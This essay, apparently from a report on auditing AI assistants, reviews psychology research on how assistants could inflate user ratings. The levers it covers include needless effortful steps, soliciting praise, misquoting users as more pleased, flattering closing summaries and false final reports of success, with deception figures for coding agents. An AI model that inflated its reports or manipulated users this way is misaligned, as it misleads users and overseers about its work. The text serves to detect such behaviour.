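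Visitors showed no detectable preference for streamed answers that took longer to arrive. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 1.4 percentage points in an answer's chance of winning when the wait doubled. Doubling the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

Delays before the first word may work differently. In a laboratory experiment described in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), everyone used the same model but waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an answer to begin. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful than the other two groups did, and less useful than the 9-second group did. Waiting 20 seconds brought no further benefit. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), where chatbots displayed their thinking, participants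 commonly described the thinking time as effort. Those using an emotionally supportive chatbot felt it was pausing to understand their needs, and those using an expert one said the display made them trust its suggestions more. These are self-reports, so they can't show how much such a display would raise users' ratings.

The assistant rarely controls streaming or delays, which are mostly product decisions. They can still distort comparisons between versions if one streams its answers and the other often shows stored ones. The assistant does control how it describes its work. Saying "I went through all forty pages twice" could have the same effect as the travel site's list of airlines, though none of these experiments tested such a sentence.

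### Why effort can lower an immediate rating

Making users work harder can also annoy them. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) studied this in an online programming course where students could ask for AI-generated hints and mark each one helpful or unhelpful. In the first trial, some students got a question about their own progress before seeing the hint, which they could leave blank. They marked 54.0% of hints helpful, compared with 61.0% among students who got no question. Only 33 students completed a hint request, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Hints that followed a question about planning did worst, at 43.8%, and those that followed a question about alternative approaches did best, at 66.7%. These figures come from only 16 and 18 ratings, and Choi and colleagues didn't test the difference.

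The second trial had 64 active students and 381 ratings. Everyone had to say what the bug might be, and half also had to say how it affected the program and how they might fix it. The longer question led more students to propose a solution, and it lowered satisfaction with the hints (p = 0.017). It had no detectable effect on whether their next submission worked.

Two features of the trial weaken the evidence that effort affected satisfaction. The system fed students' answers to the model that wrote the hints, so the two groups may have received different hints. The statistical test also treated each rating as independent, although students gave about six each on average, so a few dissatisfied students could have produced much of the gap. Even so, the result runs against the idea that extra work makes people value help more.

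Students judged each hint on the spot, so they might still have rated it higher later. When they judged it, they had done the extra thinking but hadn't yet benefited from it. They could also still blame the system for the trouble, which is easier than deciding that the trouble was worthwhile. A month later, a student might remember working out the bug but not the irritation. Nobody asked these students again, so this is a guess. Even a later rise wouldn't prove effort justification, because the Dutch newcomers liked their groups more by the end of the initiation whether it had been harsh or mild.

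Results also depend on whether users rate each message or the whole session. Suppose a charity worker wants a grant application, and an assistant asks her several questions before writing it. She gives the questions 2 out of 5 and the finished draft 5, so the messages average 3.5. Another assistant writes a draft straight away and gets 4. The first assistant looks worse on message ratings, but could well look better if she rates the whole session by the final draft. That higher score would reflect a better draft, so the questions wouldn't be a psychological lever.

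### Telling useful difficulty from needless steps

Learning researchers use the term desirable difficulties for obstacles that slow people down now but help them remember or understand later. Choi and colleagues argue that educational AI should therefore sometimes make students struggle. The argument applies only to people who want to learn.

In a transcript, the clearest sign of a useful step is that the user's answer changes what the assistant does next. Asking the charity worker how many children her after-school club serves is useful if the funder requires the number and the assistant can't find it. Asking her to retype a budget she has already pasted, or to approve each paragraph before seeing the next, probably isn't. Asking her to choose between "warm", "friendly" and "welcoming" looks like consultation, but it is needless if the assistant then writes the paragraph it would have written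 anyway. An auditor can test for this by changing her answer, rerunning the conversation several times, and seeing whether the draft changes more than it does between runs with the same answer.

Withholding is harder to spot. An assistant that could have fixed all four errors in a file may fix one at a time and wait for the user to report the next. The auditor would need to know that the assistant could have found the others, for example because it listed them in its reasoning or found them at once in a fresh session.

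Remarks about effort need the same scrutiny. "We really had to fight for this one" makes the struggle more memorable without helping the user, and it is especially suspect when the assistant's own errors caused the struggle. Claims about the assistant's work are often easier to check, because its logs show which files it opened and which tests it ran. If it says it consulted twelve sources but opened only three, the claim is false. A true account can be useful when it names the sources and what each supports, because the user can verify those details but not a phrase like "after extensive analysis."

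Most needless steps probably come from clumsiness or excessive caution and, judging by the hint study, are likely to lower an assistant's ratings. An auditor has reason to suspect a lever only if sessions with such steps are rated higher than sessions that reached the same result without them.

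## Self-perception and consistency: standing by what one has said

People partly work out what they think from what they have said and done, so a user who types "thanks, that's perfect" halfway through a session may later rate it higher for having typed it. Unlike dissonance and effort justification, this effect doesn't require the user to have something uncomfortable to explain away, so it may occur even when the session is easy and pleasant.

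### Bem's outside observer

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in the 1960s as a rival to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. He argued that people often learn their own attitudes the way they learn other people's, by looking at behaviour and the circumstances around it. A woman who notices that she has played the same album all week concludes that she must like it, without feeling any discomfort or having any conflict to settle.

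The theory can explain the one-dollar lie. An onlooker who hears a student call the peg task enjoyable will attribute this to the money if he knows the student was paid $20, but will suppose the student meant it if he knows the pay was only $1. Bem thought the student interprets his own behaviour in the same way. When Bem described dissonance experiments to people who had not taken part, their guesses about the participants' attitudes followed the real results. This is suggestive, but the students, unlike Bem's onlookers, could remember the hour they had spent on spools and pegs.

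Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory explain attitude change in different cases. On most issues, people find some positions acceptable besides their favourite, and others unacceptable. Arguing for an acceptable position shouldn't cause discomfort, so any change of attitude there should come from self-perception. Arguing for an unacceptable one should produce dissonance.

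Their experiment gave some people an outside cause to blame for any tension they felt. Someone who blames the surroundings has no reason to relieve the tension by changing an opinion. Among these people, those who had committed to an unacceptable position changed their opinions no more than people who had little choice, while those who had committed to an acceptable position still changed more. David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald questioned this reading, and Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1979) replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* that neither theory alone could explain the data. One disputed experiment can't settle the matter, but the division between acceptable and unacceptable positions is a sensible guide.

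In the 39-laboratory replication, reminding people that they were free to refuse made no difference. This is hard for both theories to explain, because Bem's observer should also discount an essay that the writer had no choice about writing.

### Why a weak opinion is easier to move

Bem limited his theory to cases where people's inner evidence about their own attitudes is weak or ambiguous. Someone who loathes liver, for example, doesn't need to infer her dislike from what she eats.

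Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin tested this limit in 1981. They asked people about their everyday habits in wording that made it easy to report either environmentally friendly acts or unfriendly ones. The wording affected only which of their own habits people had in mind, but those with loosely organised views on the environment then described themselves as more or less green depending on which acts they had reported. The self-descriptions of people with well-organised views didn't change.

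People often hold only loose opinions about a software tool. Someone who has used an assistant for two weeks to tidy up emails may not have considered how good it is until they're surveyed. They can then use their recent behaviour as evidence, such as staying for an hour, taking the second draft or saying thank you twice. A lawyer who has run the same contract through three assistants has better evidence. If self-perception inflates ratings, it should do so mostly among new users and people who can't judge the output themselves, which a developer could check.

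### From a small yes to a larger one

The best-known consistency effect is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone gets agreement to a small request before making a large one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, telephoned Californian housewives and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the large request. In a second experiment, the technique worked even when different people made the two requests.

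The average effect is far smaller. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by James Dillard and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.17 under the best conditions. If half of all people agree to the large request, that means roughly 58% agree when the small request comes first and 42% when it doesn't. The topic had to be a good cause. Incentives for the first favour also mattered, as Bem would expect, since people who are paid can attribute their behaviour to the payment. According to the designer Yu-kai Chou, a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine found the effect in only one of the countries in 2003 and in neither by 2013.

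Even when the foot-in-the-door technique works, it is poor evidence for self-perception in particular. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that a small request can set off, including self-perception, commitment, conformity and reactance, which is the urge to resist pressure. Reactance may explain an exception reported in *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), which varied the delay and the person asking. People became less likely to agree when the same person made the large request straight after the small one, as an assistant does when it asks for one favour after another.

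These experiments also measured whether people did what someone asked, and rarely whether they came to like anything more. They are therefore more relevant to whether a user will agree to fill in a survey than to the score the user gives.

### Believing one's own description

Other research measures opinions. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man whose behaviour they could describe kindly or unkindly, for instance as persistent or as stubborn. The students then wrote a description of him for someone they believed either liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the reader, and their own memory and liking of the man later shifted towards what they had written. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such shift. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect.

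The effect has limits that matter for chatbots. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues later found that people's memories didn't follow their descriptions when they had slanted those descriptions for money or to amuse the listener. The effect seems to depend on people feeling that they are reaching a shared view with someone they trust. Several teams have found it, but mostly in modest samples and with variations on the same task. It is unclear whether a polite "that's great" to software counts as reaching a shared view, and the answer probably depends on whether the user treats the assistant as a colleague or as a search box.

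### False reports of one's own choice

In the face-swapping experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people came to stand by a choice they had never made. The researchers call the failure to notice such swaps choice blindness. Forty people went through 120 swaps in total and detected about a third, including those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they were shown the same pairs again, they chose the same face as before in 93.3% of the ordinary trials but 56.6% of the swapped ones. Where they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so most of these choices now went to the face they had originally rejected. At the end they rated each face individually, and the rejected faces from swapped trials scored 5.2 out of 10, against 4.6 for other rejected faces.

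Choice blindness is well established. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a supermarket stall and secretly switched jams and teas after shoppers had picked a favourite. The shoppers didn't notice most of the switches. There is less evidence that preferences change afterwards, and much of it comes from one group, the Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University, as the lab's publication list shows. But a separate team saw liking shift in the same direction in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014).

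*False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018), is the Lund study that most resembles the case of a misquoted user. The researchers altered people's answers to a political survey and then showed them the altered answers as their own. People corrected only about half of the alterations, and a week later their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had to give arguments for the answer they supposedly held.

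Self-perception would explain all this, but so would other theories. *The right face at the wrong place* (2023) lists dissonance, better memory for things people believe they chose, learning from false feedback, and a wish to be consistent. For someone auditing an assistant, whether the person believes they made the choice matters more than which explanation is right. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, ratings of the chosen option in the blind-choice experiments didn't rise when people thought a computer had chosen it.

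### Asking customers for praise

The evidence closest to the case of an AI assistant comes from customer surveys. *Mere Measurement “Plus”* (Bone, Lemon and colleagues, 2016) reports two field experiments in which some customers had to say what they had liked before answering the usual questions.

| | Ordinary survey | Praise question first |
|---|---|---|
| **Portrait studios: customers** | 14,468 | 7,260 |
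| Average spending over the next year | $132.25 | $143.16 |
| **Software trial: users** | 90 | 96 |
| Likely to buy (0–10) | 4.93 | 6.19 |
| Likely to recommend it (0–10) | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| Would defend it against criticism (0–10) | 6.44 | 7.01 |
| Would go out of their way to support the company (0–10) | 5.32 | 6.30 |
| Average spending over the next 30 days | $6.66 | $8.85 |

The larger experiment took place at an American chain of portrait studios, which printed a survey phone number on its receipts. For three months, about a third of the callers first heard an open question about what had gone well on their visit. Over the following year, they spent on average $10.91 (8.25%) more than the other callers. Spending varied so much between customers that this difference is only about 0.06 standard deviations, which takes thousands of people to detect. The difference falls to $7.78 after adjusting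 for earlier spending, past ratings and local income. The paper doesn't explain how the firm assigned callers to the two surveys, though BYU News, from the university of some of the researchers, describes the groups as randomly selected.

The appendix reports how callers rated the studios on a five-point scale. They gave these ratings after the praise question, so it could have raised their scores. The two groups' averages differed by 0.04 points or less on nine of the ten rating questions, and by 0.16 on the tenth. Most averages were close to 4.5, which left little room for a rise. Still, the largest study of this lever found a small change in what people bought and almost none in how they rated the service.

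Bone and colleagues also looked at callers who rated their photographs "poor". Those who had heard the praise question later spent $107.79, against $69.62 for the others. The two groups may not be comparable, because the question came before the ratings and could have changed who said "poor". There also can't have been many of these callers, given how high the average ratings were.

The software experiment looks much closer to the case of an AI product. Users of a free trial got a survey link by email 18 days after downloading the program, and one version of the survey opened by asking what they had particularly liked. Ratings did rise with that version, by between 0.57 and 1.26 points on an eleven-point scale. But only about 2% of those invited took the survey, so the comparison rests on 186 people who were unusually willing to give their opinion.

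The 33% increase in spending reported from the same experiment isn't statistically reliable. Only 24 of the 186 users (12.9%) bought anything, spending about $60 each. Because the other 162 spent nothing, the standard deviation must be at least $20. The reported test (t = 2.27) implies a standard deviation of about $6.60, apparently because it pooled these users with 18,826 others who took no survey and mostly spent nothing. With a standard deviation of $20, the $2.19 difference gives a t of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

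Bone and colleagues also report that people who completed even the ordinary survey spent far more than people who ignored it, and they treat this as an effect of answering questions. But keen customers are also more likely to answer surveys, which could explain some of the gap. In a study of a direct-marketing firm by Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2016), surveys seemed to raise purchases by 15%, but after correcting for whom the firm asked and who replied, the estimated effect was a drop of more than 17%. Comparing the two versions of the survey is safer, because everyone in that comparison chose to take part.

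Bone and colleagues explain their results mainly through memory. The question prompts people to look for good moments, and putting those moments into words makes them easier to recall later. This explanation differs from Bem's, which relies on inference, but the results are consistent with both. The experiments also didn't include a question asking for complaints, which might have had the opposite effect.

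The slant of the question probably matters more than the act of writing. Liu (2026) compared people who rated a service before writing a review with people who wrote the review first. Those who wrote first gave less extreme ratings, lower for good service and higher for bad. This suggests that a neutral invitation to write doesn't simply raise scores.

Bone and colleagues warn that an ambitious manager could add a praise question to a survey and take credit for the higher scores. Bettencourt (2017), in *Want to Increase Sales*, likewise told marketing executives to watch for attempts to manipulate scores through the timing and wording of questions. An assistant that asks for praise a minute before the survey in effect puts a praise question at the start, without anyone editing the survey.

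### How an assistant could use the user's own words

Suppose a school cook spends an hour planning a month of menus with an assistant. Halfway through, it asks, "What's been the most helpful part so far?" The question presupposes that something was helpful. She types that the allergy table was handy. When the survey appears, the allergy table comes to mind first, and she has already told the assistant that she was pleased. This version is the closest to the software trial, but the studio result is a reason not to expect a large effect. The question could even lower her rating if it makes her expect a survey. Bone and colleagues recount a 2001 study by Chezy Ofir and Itamar Simonson in which customers who expected to evaluate a service watched it more critically and gave more weight to what went wrong.

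The assistant could also repeat her thanks. If she typed "great, thanks" after the table, it might end with, "I'm so glad the allergy table was exactly what you needed." Bem's onlooker would attribute "great, thanks" to politeness and learn little from it. The assistant's version is stronger than what she wrote and omits that she may only have been polite. None of the experiments tested this, and repeating thanks warmly is also ordinary politeness, so a single instance means very little.

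Misquoting is more serious. The cook says of the second week's menu, "fine, we can live with that", and half an hour later the assistant refers to "the second week, which you loved". The survey study by Strandberg and colleagues suggests that she may well accept the misquote, and that asking her to explain what she loved would make the inflated opinion more likely to last. Unlike the study's participants, she can scroll up to check what she said, but few people do that over a menu.

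Software can also supply the words, for example through a button with a ready-made reply such as "Perfect, thank you!" In a dissertation on online reviews, Beck found across six studies that customers were more likely to share a comment when the firm offered them a pre-written positive one. Beck measured sharing, not liking, so clicks on such a button are better evidence of convenience than of what users think of the assistant.

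### Check-ins that also invite complaints

Assistants need to ask how things are going. Asking "Is the second week close to what you wanted, or should I change it?" lets the cook object while objecting is still useful. Asking "What's been most helpful?" can help too if the assistant uses her answer to plan the other weeks, but otherwise it only elicits a compliment.

A check-in that invites complaints may still raise ratings, because a user who has already reported a fault may feel less need to mark the session down for it. *Digital Therapy for Negative Consumption Experiences* (Wu and Morwitz, 2024) found that some ways of writing about a bad purchase helped people recover from it and made them more willing to buy again. But a developer who gets a higher score this way also gets the complaint, and can fix the fault.

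The timing of an assistant's check-ins across many sessions helps show whether they are likely to produce useful feedback or just praise. Asking is most useful after a user sounds doubtful. If the assistant asks mainly after users have thanked it, it will get a lot of praise but little information about how well it is doing.

Misquotes are the easiest of these to find because the transcript contains the user's actual words. A program can find every sentence in which the assistant reports what the user said or liked and compare it with what the user typed. Some errors will be innocent, particularly in long sessions where the model works from a shortened version of the earlier conversation. But innocent errors should sometimes make users sound less pleased than they were. If 90 out of 100 misquotes make users sound happier than they were, the assistant has a bias that could inflate its ratings.

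## Closing summaries: the last moment and the account of what was achieved

A closing summary, the assistant's own account of what it did and achieved, can change how users remember the whole session. It could raise ratings in two ways. Users often read it just before a survey appears, and people tend to give extra weight to the end of an experience. It also describes what happened, and after an hour of work users may remember the session too vaguely to contradict it.

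### Peaks, endings and length

In its simplest form, the peak-end rule predicts that people's judgment of a past episode depends on only two of its moments:

remembered value = (peak + end) / 2.

The formula doesn't include the length of the episode, so it can give a lower score to an episode with more total discomfort. In 1992 Varey and Kahneman showed people the discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it adds five minutes of discomfort. The formula gives 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one.

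Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, looked for the same pattern in people's memories of their own experiences. They showed 32 students film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (an amputation). Each clip came in a short version and one about three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then gave each clip an overall rating when it ended. The average correlations with that overall rating were as follows.

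| | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Most intense moment | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Last ten seconds | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Last ten seconds, with the peak held constant | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Length, with peak and end held constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

A clip's length made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for its peak and end. The evidence about endings is weaker. A clip that was horrible at its worst was usually still horrible when it stopped, so the peak and end measures largely overlapped. With the peak held constant, the ending of an unpleasant clip had no detectable effect.

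Another experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe is a better test because it changes only the ending. People held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most picked the longer one.

People also have to know that an interaction is ending for its last moments to shape their overall judgment. In 1991 Fredrickson had new acquaintances talk to each other in three half-hour sessions. Some thought they would not meet again, and their feelings during the last conversation closely matched their view of the relationship as a whole. There was no such match among those who expected to continue on another day.

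Sessions with an assistant often have no clear ending, because the user gets what they need and closes the window. A closing summary signals that the work is over. If Fredrickson's result applies here, that signal could give the summary more weight in the user's evaluation than the same text would have had in the middle of the session.

### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the effect of endings on 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients reported their pain every minute during the examination. For a random half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the usual ending. Staff learned which ending to give only in the final stage of the examination,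 so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then.

| | Usual ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Total discomfort, looking back (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

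The peak-end formula predicts remembered pain of 5.3 for the usual ending and 4.85 for the gentler one. This drop of 0.45 is close to the actual drop of 0.5, whereas average pain was only 0.2 lower with the gentler ending. Patients who had the gentler ending happened to report slightly less pain early on, so chance may explain some of the difference in remembered pain.

The effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Patients' memories also reflected the rest of the procedure. Their average pain predicted how much pain they remembered (r = 0.56) better than the pain at their worst moment (0.44) or in the last few minutes (0.33).

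The evidence that the better memory changed what patients did is weaker. The five-point difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what it found, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the gentler ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a plausible range of 2% to 96%. Ending a session with an AI assistant pleasantly may likewise not bring users back more often.

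### How well the rule holds elsewhere

Meta-analysis supports the peak-end rule much more strongly than it supports the typical finding about dissonance. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between how people felt at the peak and end of an experience and how they later judged it. Peak and end therefore account for about a third of the variance in judgments. The beginning of an experience was a weaker predictor, and its length had essentially no predictive value.

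But the plain average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak and end did, so retrospective ratings follow how the whole experience went. A high correlation between judgments and the peak and end also can't show that people ignore the other moments, because a session that is good throughout will usually have a good peak and a good end.

Most of these experiences lasted minutes or hours. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analyzed four samples totaling 1,889 people, who had made 131,575 reports of how they felt during everyday life. Peaks and endings again had a disproportionate influence on how people later judged their well-being over the whole period. The influence varied with how general or specific the question was, and with whether the "end" meant the last report, the last day or the last week. Scharbert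 and colleagues suggest that this variation points to ways of reducing the effect, so a company that surveys its users might be able to reduce it by rewording its question.

The rule may not apply at all to small pleasures that people judge on the spot. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, gave small gifts to 988 people aged 2 to 97 in three experiments. In the first, people who received a Mars bar rated their happiness with it at an average of 5.72 on a seven-point scale. Others received a Mars bar and then a lollipop, which most people liked less. According to the rule, the lollipop should have lowered their rating, but their average was 5.76.

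These people had nothing to remember, because they gave their rating as soon as they had the sweets. A thumbs-up on a single answer is similar, so a friendly last line probably does little for ratings of one message. It could do more when users rate a whole session, most of which they have to recall. In a monthly survey, one closing message among dozens matters little unless the assistant writes such messages every time.

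### What one pleasant message does to the arithmetic

Suppose a user's session has five stretches of equal length, which the user would have rated 4, 5, 3, 8 and 4 out of 10 at the time. The average is 4.8. The peak is 8 and the end is 4, so the peak-end formula gives 6.

Now the assistant adds a warm closing summary, which the user would rate 7. If reading it takes as long as each of the other stretches, the average rating of the experience rises by about 0.4, to 5.2. The peak-end figure, which is the predicted memory of the session, rises by 1.5, to 7.5, because the session now ends on a 7 instead of a 4.

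A real summary is much shorter than that. If each stretch lasted 15 minutes and the summary takes one minute to read, the average rises only from 4.80 to 4.83, while the peak-end figure still rises by 1.5, to 7.5. Ratings would rise by less than 1.5, since people don't rely on those two moments alone. If people gave equal weight to the average and the peak-end figure, ratings would rise by about 0.8.

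The formula also predicts that a warm ending can lower the rating. If the same five stretches had been reordered to end on the 8, the peak-end figure would already be 8, and adding a 7 would lower it to 7.5. A pleasant closing message should therefore help most after a session that ended badly. If an auditor finds that an assistant's goodbyes are warmest after a failed last step, that is the pattern that would raise its ratings most, although ordinary tact could also produce it. At least one chatbot trained on users' reactions learned to say goodbye more often.

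### Remembering a worse start

A summary can also change the user's memory of the starting point. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported a study of university students who wanted to improve their study skills. All the students rated their skills, then a random half took a three-week course while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone to recall their earlier ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no consistent error.

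The course did not improve the students' grades. But compared with students on the waiting list, those who took it believed their skills had improved more and expected better results. Six months later, they remembered their grades for that term as higher than they had been. Conway and Ross concluded that people who expect a course to help can find improvement by revising their memory of what they were like before it.

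A student who rated herself 5 both before and after the course has not improved by her own ratings. If she remembers the first rating as a 3, she will think she has improved by two points.

The course may have taught students what good study habits are, so that they realised how poor their own had been. Researchers call this response shift, and it would make the later judgment more accurate than the first. This explanation doesn't fit the study very well, because Conway and Ross asked students what they had said at the time, not what they now thought of their old habits. Some students may have given their current opinion anyway.

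Medical and workplace studies have found similar gaps. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* reports that the recollections of hernia and gallbladder surgery patients implied a bigger improvement than their ratings from before and after the operation. In *Evaluation of a Workplace Active Rest Program in Office Workers*, most of the benefits appeared only when staff looked back. Their earlier and later answers showed a noticeable improvement only in their neck muscles.

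In *From chump to champ* (2001), Ross and Anne Wilson found that people criticised their distant past selves more than their present ones, even when ratings from the time showed no improvement. They argued that people make such errors because criticising a past self helps them feel good about the present one. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) challenges this explanation with six experiments on 1,796 people. People were most negative about the features that set their past selves apart from their present ones, but the experiments gave no evidence that they did this to feel good. If that is right, a summary that dwells on differences between "before" and "after" might make the start look worse without criticising it.

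The error can also run the other way. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* covers 335 participants in courses on technical medical skills. They rated their level in 35 skills before the course, then rated that starting level again after it ended. The two ratings differed reliably for 23 skills, and for 22 of those the later rating was higher, which made the courses look less useful. Hindsight alone therefore won't reliably inflate users' evaluations of an assistant.

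A closing summary could remove that uncertainty by describing a low starting point, such as "You came in with only a rough idea." Few people will scroll back to check. None of these studies had anyone else describe the starting point, so the closest evidence is the survey experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, in which people often accepted false answers as their own. The lever should work best when the starting point is hard to measure, as with a vague plan for a novel. It should work less well on someone who pasted in a finished 900-word article, because they know fairly well what they had.

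Assistants may also improve the user's contribution while repeating it. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) discusses a Stanford study in which 36.3% of companion chatbots' messages returned users' words in a more polished and confident form. Kim writes about people's understanding of their own feelings and doesn't discuss ratings. But if a closing summary does the same to a half-formed idea, the user may see the polish as something the session achieved.

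### Final reports that claim too much

The assistant can also make the improvement look bigger by exaggerating the result. This matters most with agents, assistants that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by editing files and running programs. The user may see little of an agent's work except the final report.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published figures on deception, meaning answers that misrepresent what a model did or how it reasoned. Some came from impossible coding tasks, where any report of success had to be false. OpenAI counted deception in 47.4% of these tasks for its older model o3 and in 16.5% for GPT-5. In another check, it removed the images from questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

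Tests like these exaggerate how often users meet the problem, because they create situations in which an honest assistant would have only bad news to report. OpenAI put the rate of misleading answers at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Both models are now old, and the figures cover all kinds of misleading answers, not only false final reports.

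They also don't show that users gave the false reports higher ratings. Users plausibly would, as long as the falsehood stays hidden, because someone who reads that all the tests pass has no memory of a failing test to contradict the report. Asking for a second rating after a week or two would catch some of these cases.

A false closing summary can raise a user's rating even without a flattering tone, and an auditor can often detect it by comparing its claims with the agent's work. If the summary mentions tests, the auditor can check the logs to see whether the agent ran them after its last change to the code. For office work, the auditor may have to open the file. If the agent says it reconciled every invoice, for example, the totals in its spreadsheet should match.

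### References to earlier conversations

Summaries sometimes refer to earlier sessions, with phrases like "building on the plan we made last week". In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied how such references relate to satisfaction. For four months, 40 people chatted with Luke, a diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini, and rated each session from 1 to 7. The software randomly set how much of the earlier conversations Luke could draw on in each session.

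Giving the model more memory barely changed users' ratings. With access to every earlier conversation, the model correctly answered 70.1% of the questions in standard memory tests, compared with 19.7% when it had only a summary. Yet the average user rating in every other condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of the average in the summary-only condition.

Users gave higher ratings to sessions in which they themselves explicitly referred to past conversations, with phrases like "last time" or "as I mentioned". This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned users to refer back. Someone who is enjoying the conversation, or has a long story to continue, may be more likely both to refer back and to give a high rating.

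Sumida and colleagues then looked at 48 sessions, from 16 users, in which the user brought up something from an earlier conversation. In 11 of them, Luke's reply showed that it remembered, and users rated these sessions 0.56 standard deviations higher than the other 37. The evidence for this difference is weak. One test gave a p-value of 0.046, the main model gave 0.082, and a stricter test that compared sessions only within each user gave 0.23. The software randomised what Luke could look up, but not whether Luke used it, so a clear, cheerful message from the user might have led to both a better reply and a better rating.

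Luke also mentioned earlier conversations unprompted in 64 cases where the session had a usable rating. The accuracy of the details had no detectable connection with users' ratings of these sessions. In eight cases Luke's timing was poor, for instance because the user had just changed the topic, and ratings were about half a standard deviation lower than usual. Mentioning shared history in a closing message therefore doesn't necessarily raise an assistant's score, at least among people keeping a diary. Users trying to finish a task may react differently.

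Participants could read summaries of their earlier conversations before each session. These resemble closing summaries, but every participant had access to them, so the study can't show whether they raised ratings.

The study does show how unreliable an assistant's account of the past can be. Sumida and colleagues reran 72 moments at which users had referred to an earlier conversation, giving the model the full history each time. It invented details in 17 replies (23.6%) and correctly used earlier details in only six. Newer models did better, with GPT-5.5, for example, showing some memory of the topic about half the time. The rerun didn't reward the model for flattery, so a false recollection in a closing summary isn't in itself a sign that training on ratings produced it.

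### Two summaries of one session

The secretary of a rowing club asks an assistant to merge two membership lists and write a reminder about fees. The lists, of 131 and 97 names, are tidy and have the same columns. The assistant's first merge leaves out 11 members who have no email address, and it puts them back after the secretary notices. It removes nine exact duplicates, which leaves 219 names, and finds six more pairs that may be the same person but doesn't resolve them. It then drafts the reminder, and the secretary rewrites the opening. Nobody tests the mail merge that will put each member's name into the message. The session takes 50 minutes.

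An accurate summary might read:

> The merged list has 219 names, after I removed nine exact duplicates. Six more pairs may be duplicates, so I've marked them in yellow for you to check. My first merge dropped 11 members who have no email address. You spotted that, and I've put them back, but they'll need a paper letter. The reminder is finished and uses your opening. I haven't tested the mail merge, so I'd suggest sending one to yourself first.

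A flattering one might read as follows, with the inflated phrases in italics:

> *What a transformation!* You came in with *a chaotic mess of records*, and 50 minutes later you have *a fully verified membership system*. We *tracked down every duplicate* and *made sure nobody was left out*, and your reminder is *ready to send*. *Most people would need days for this.*

| Inflated phrase | What happened | How it could raise the rating |
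|---|---|---|
| "What a transformation!" | Two tidy lists became one | Exaggerates the improvement |
| "a chaotic mess of records" | The lists were in good order | Lowers the remembered start |
| "a fully verified membership system" | It is a spreadsheet that nobody has checked | Raises the claimed result |
| "tracked down every duplicate" | Six possible duplicates remain | Raises the claimed result |
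| "made sure nobody was left out" | The assistant lost 11 people and the secretary noticed | Turns an error into an achievement |
| "ready to send" | Nobody has tested the mail merge | Raises the claimed result |
| "Most people would need days for this" | The assistant has no basis for this claim | Lowers the standard of comparison |

The claim that nobody was left out is the hardest to catch, because all the members are on the list by the end. A program that compares the summary with the finished spreadsheet would pass it. Only someone who reads the middle of the transcript can see that the claim credits the assistant with the secretary's correction.

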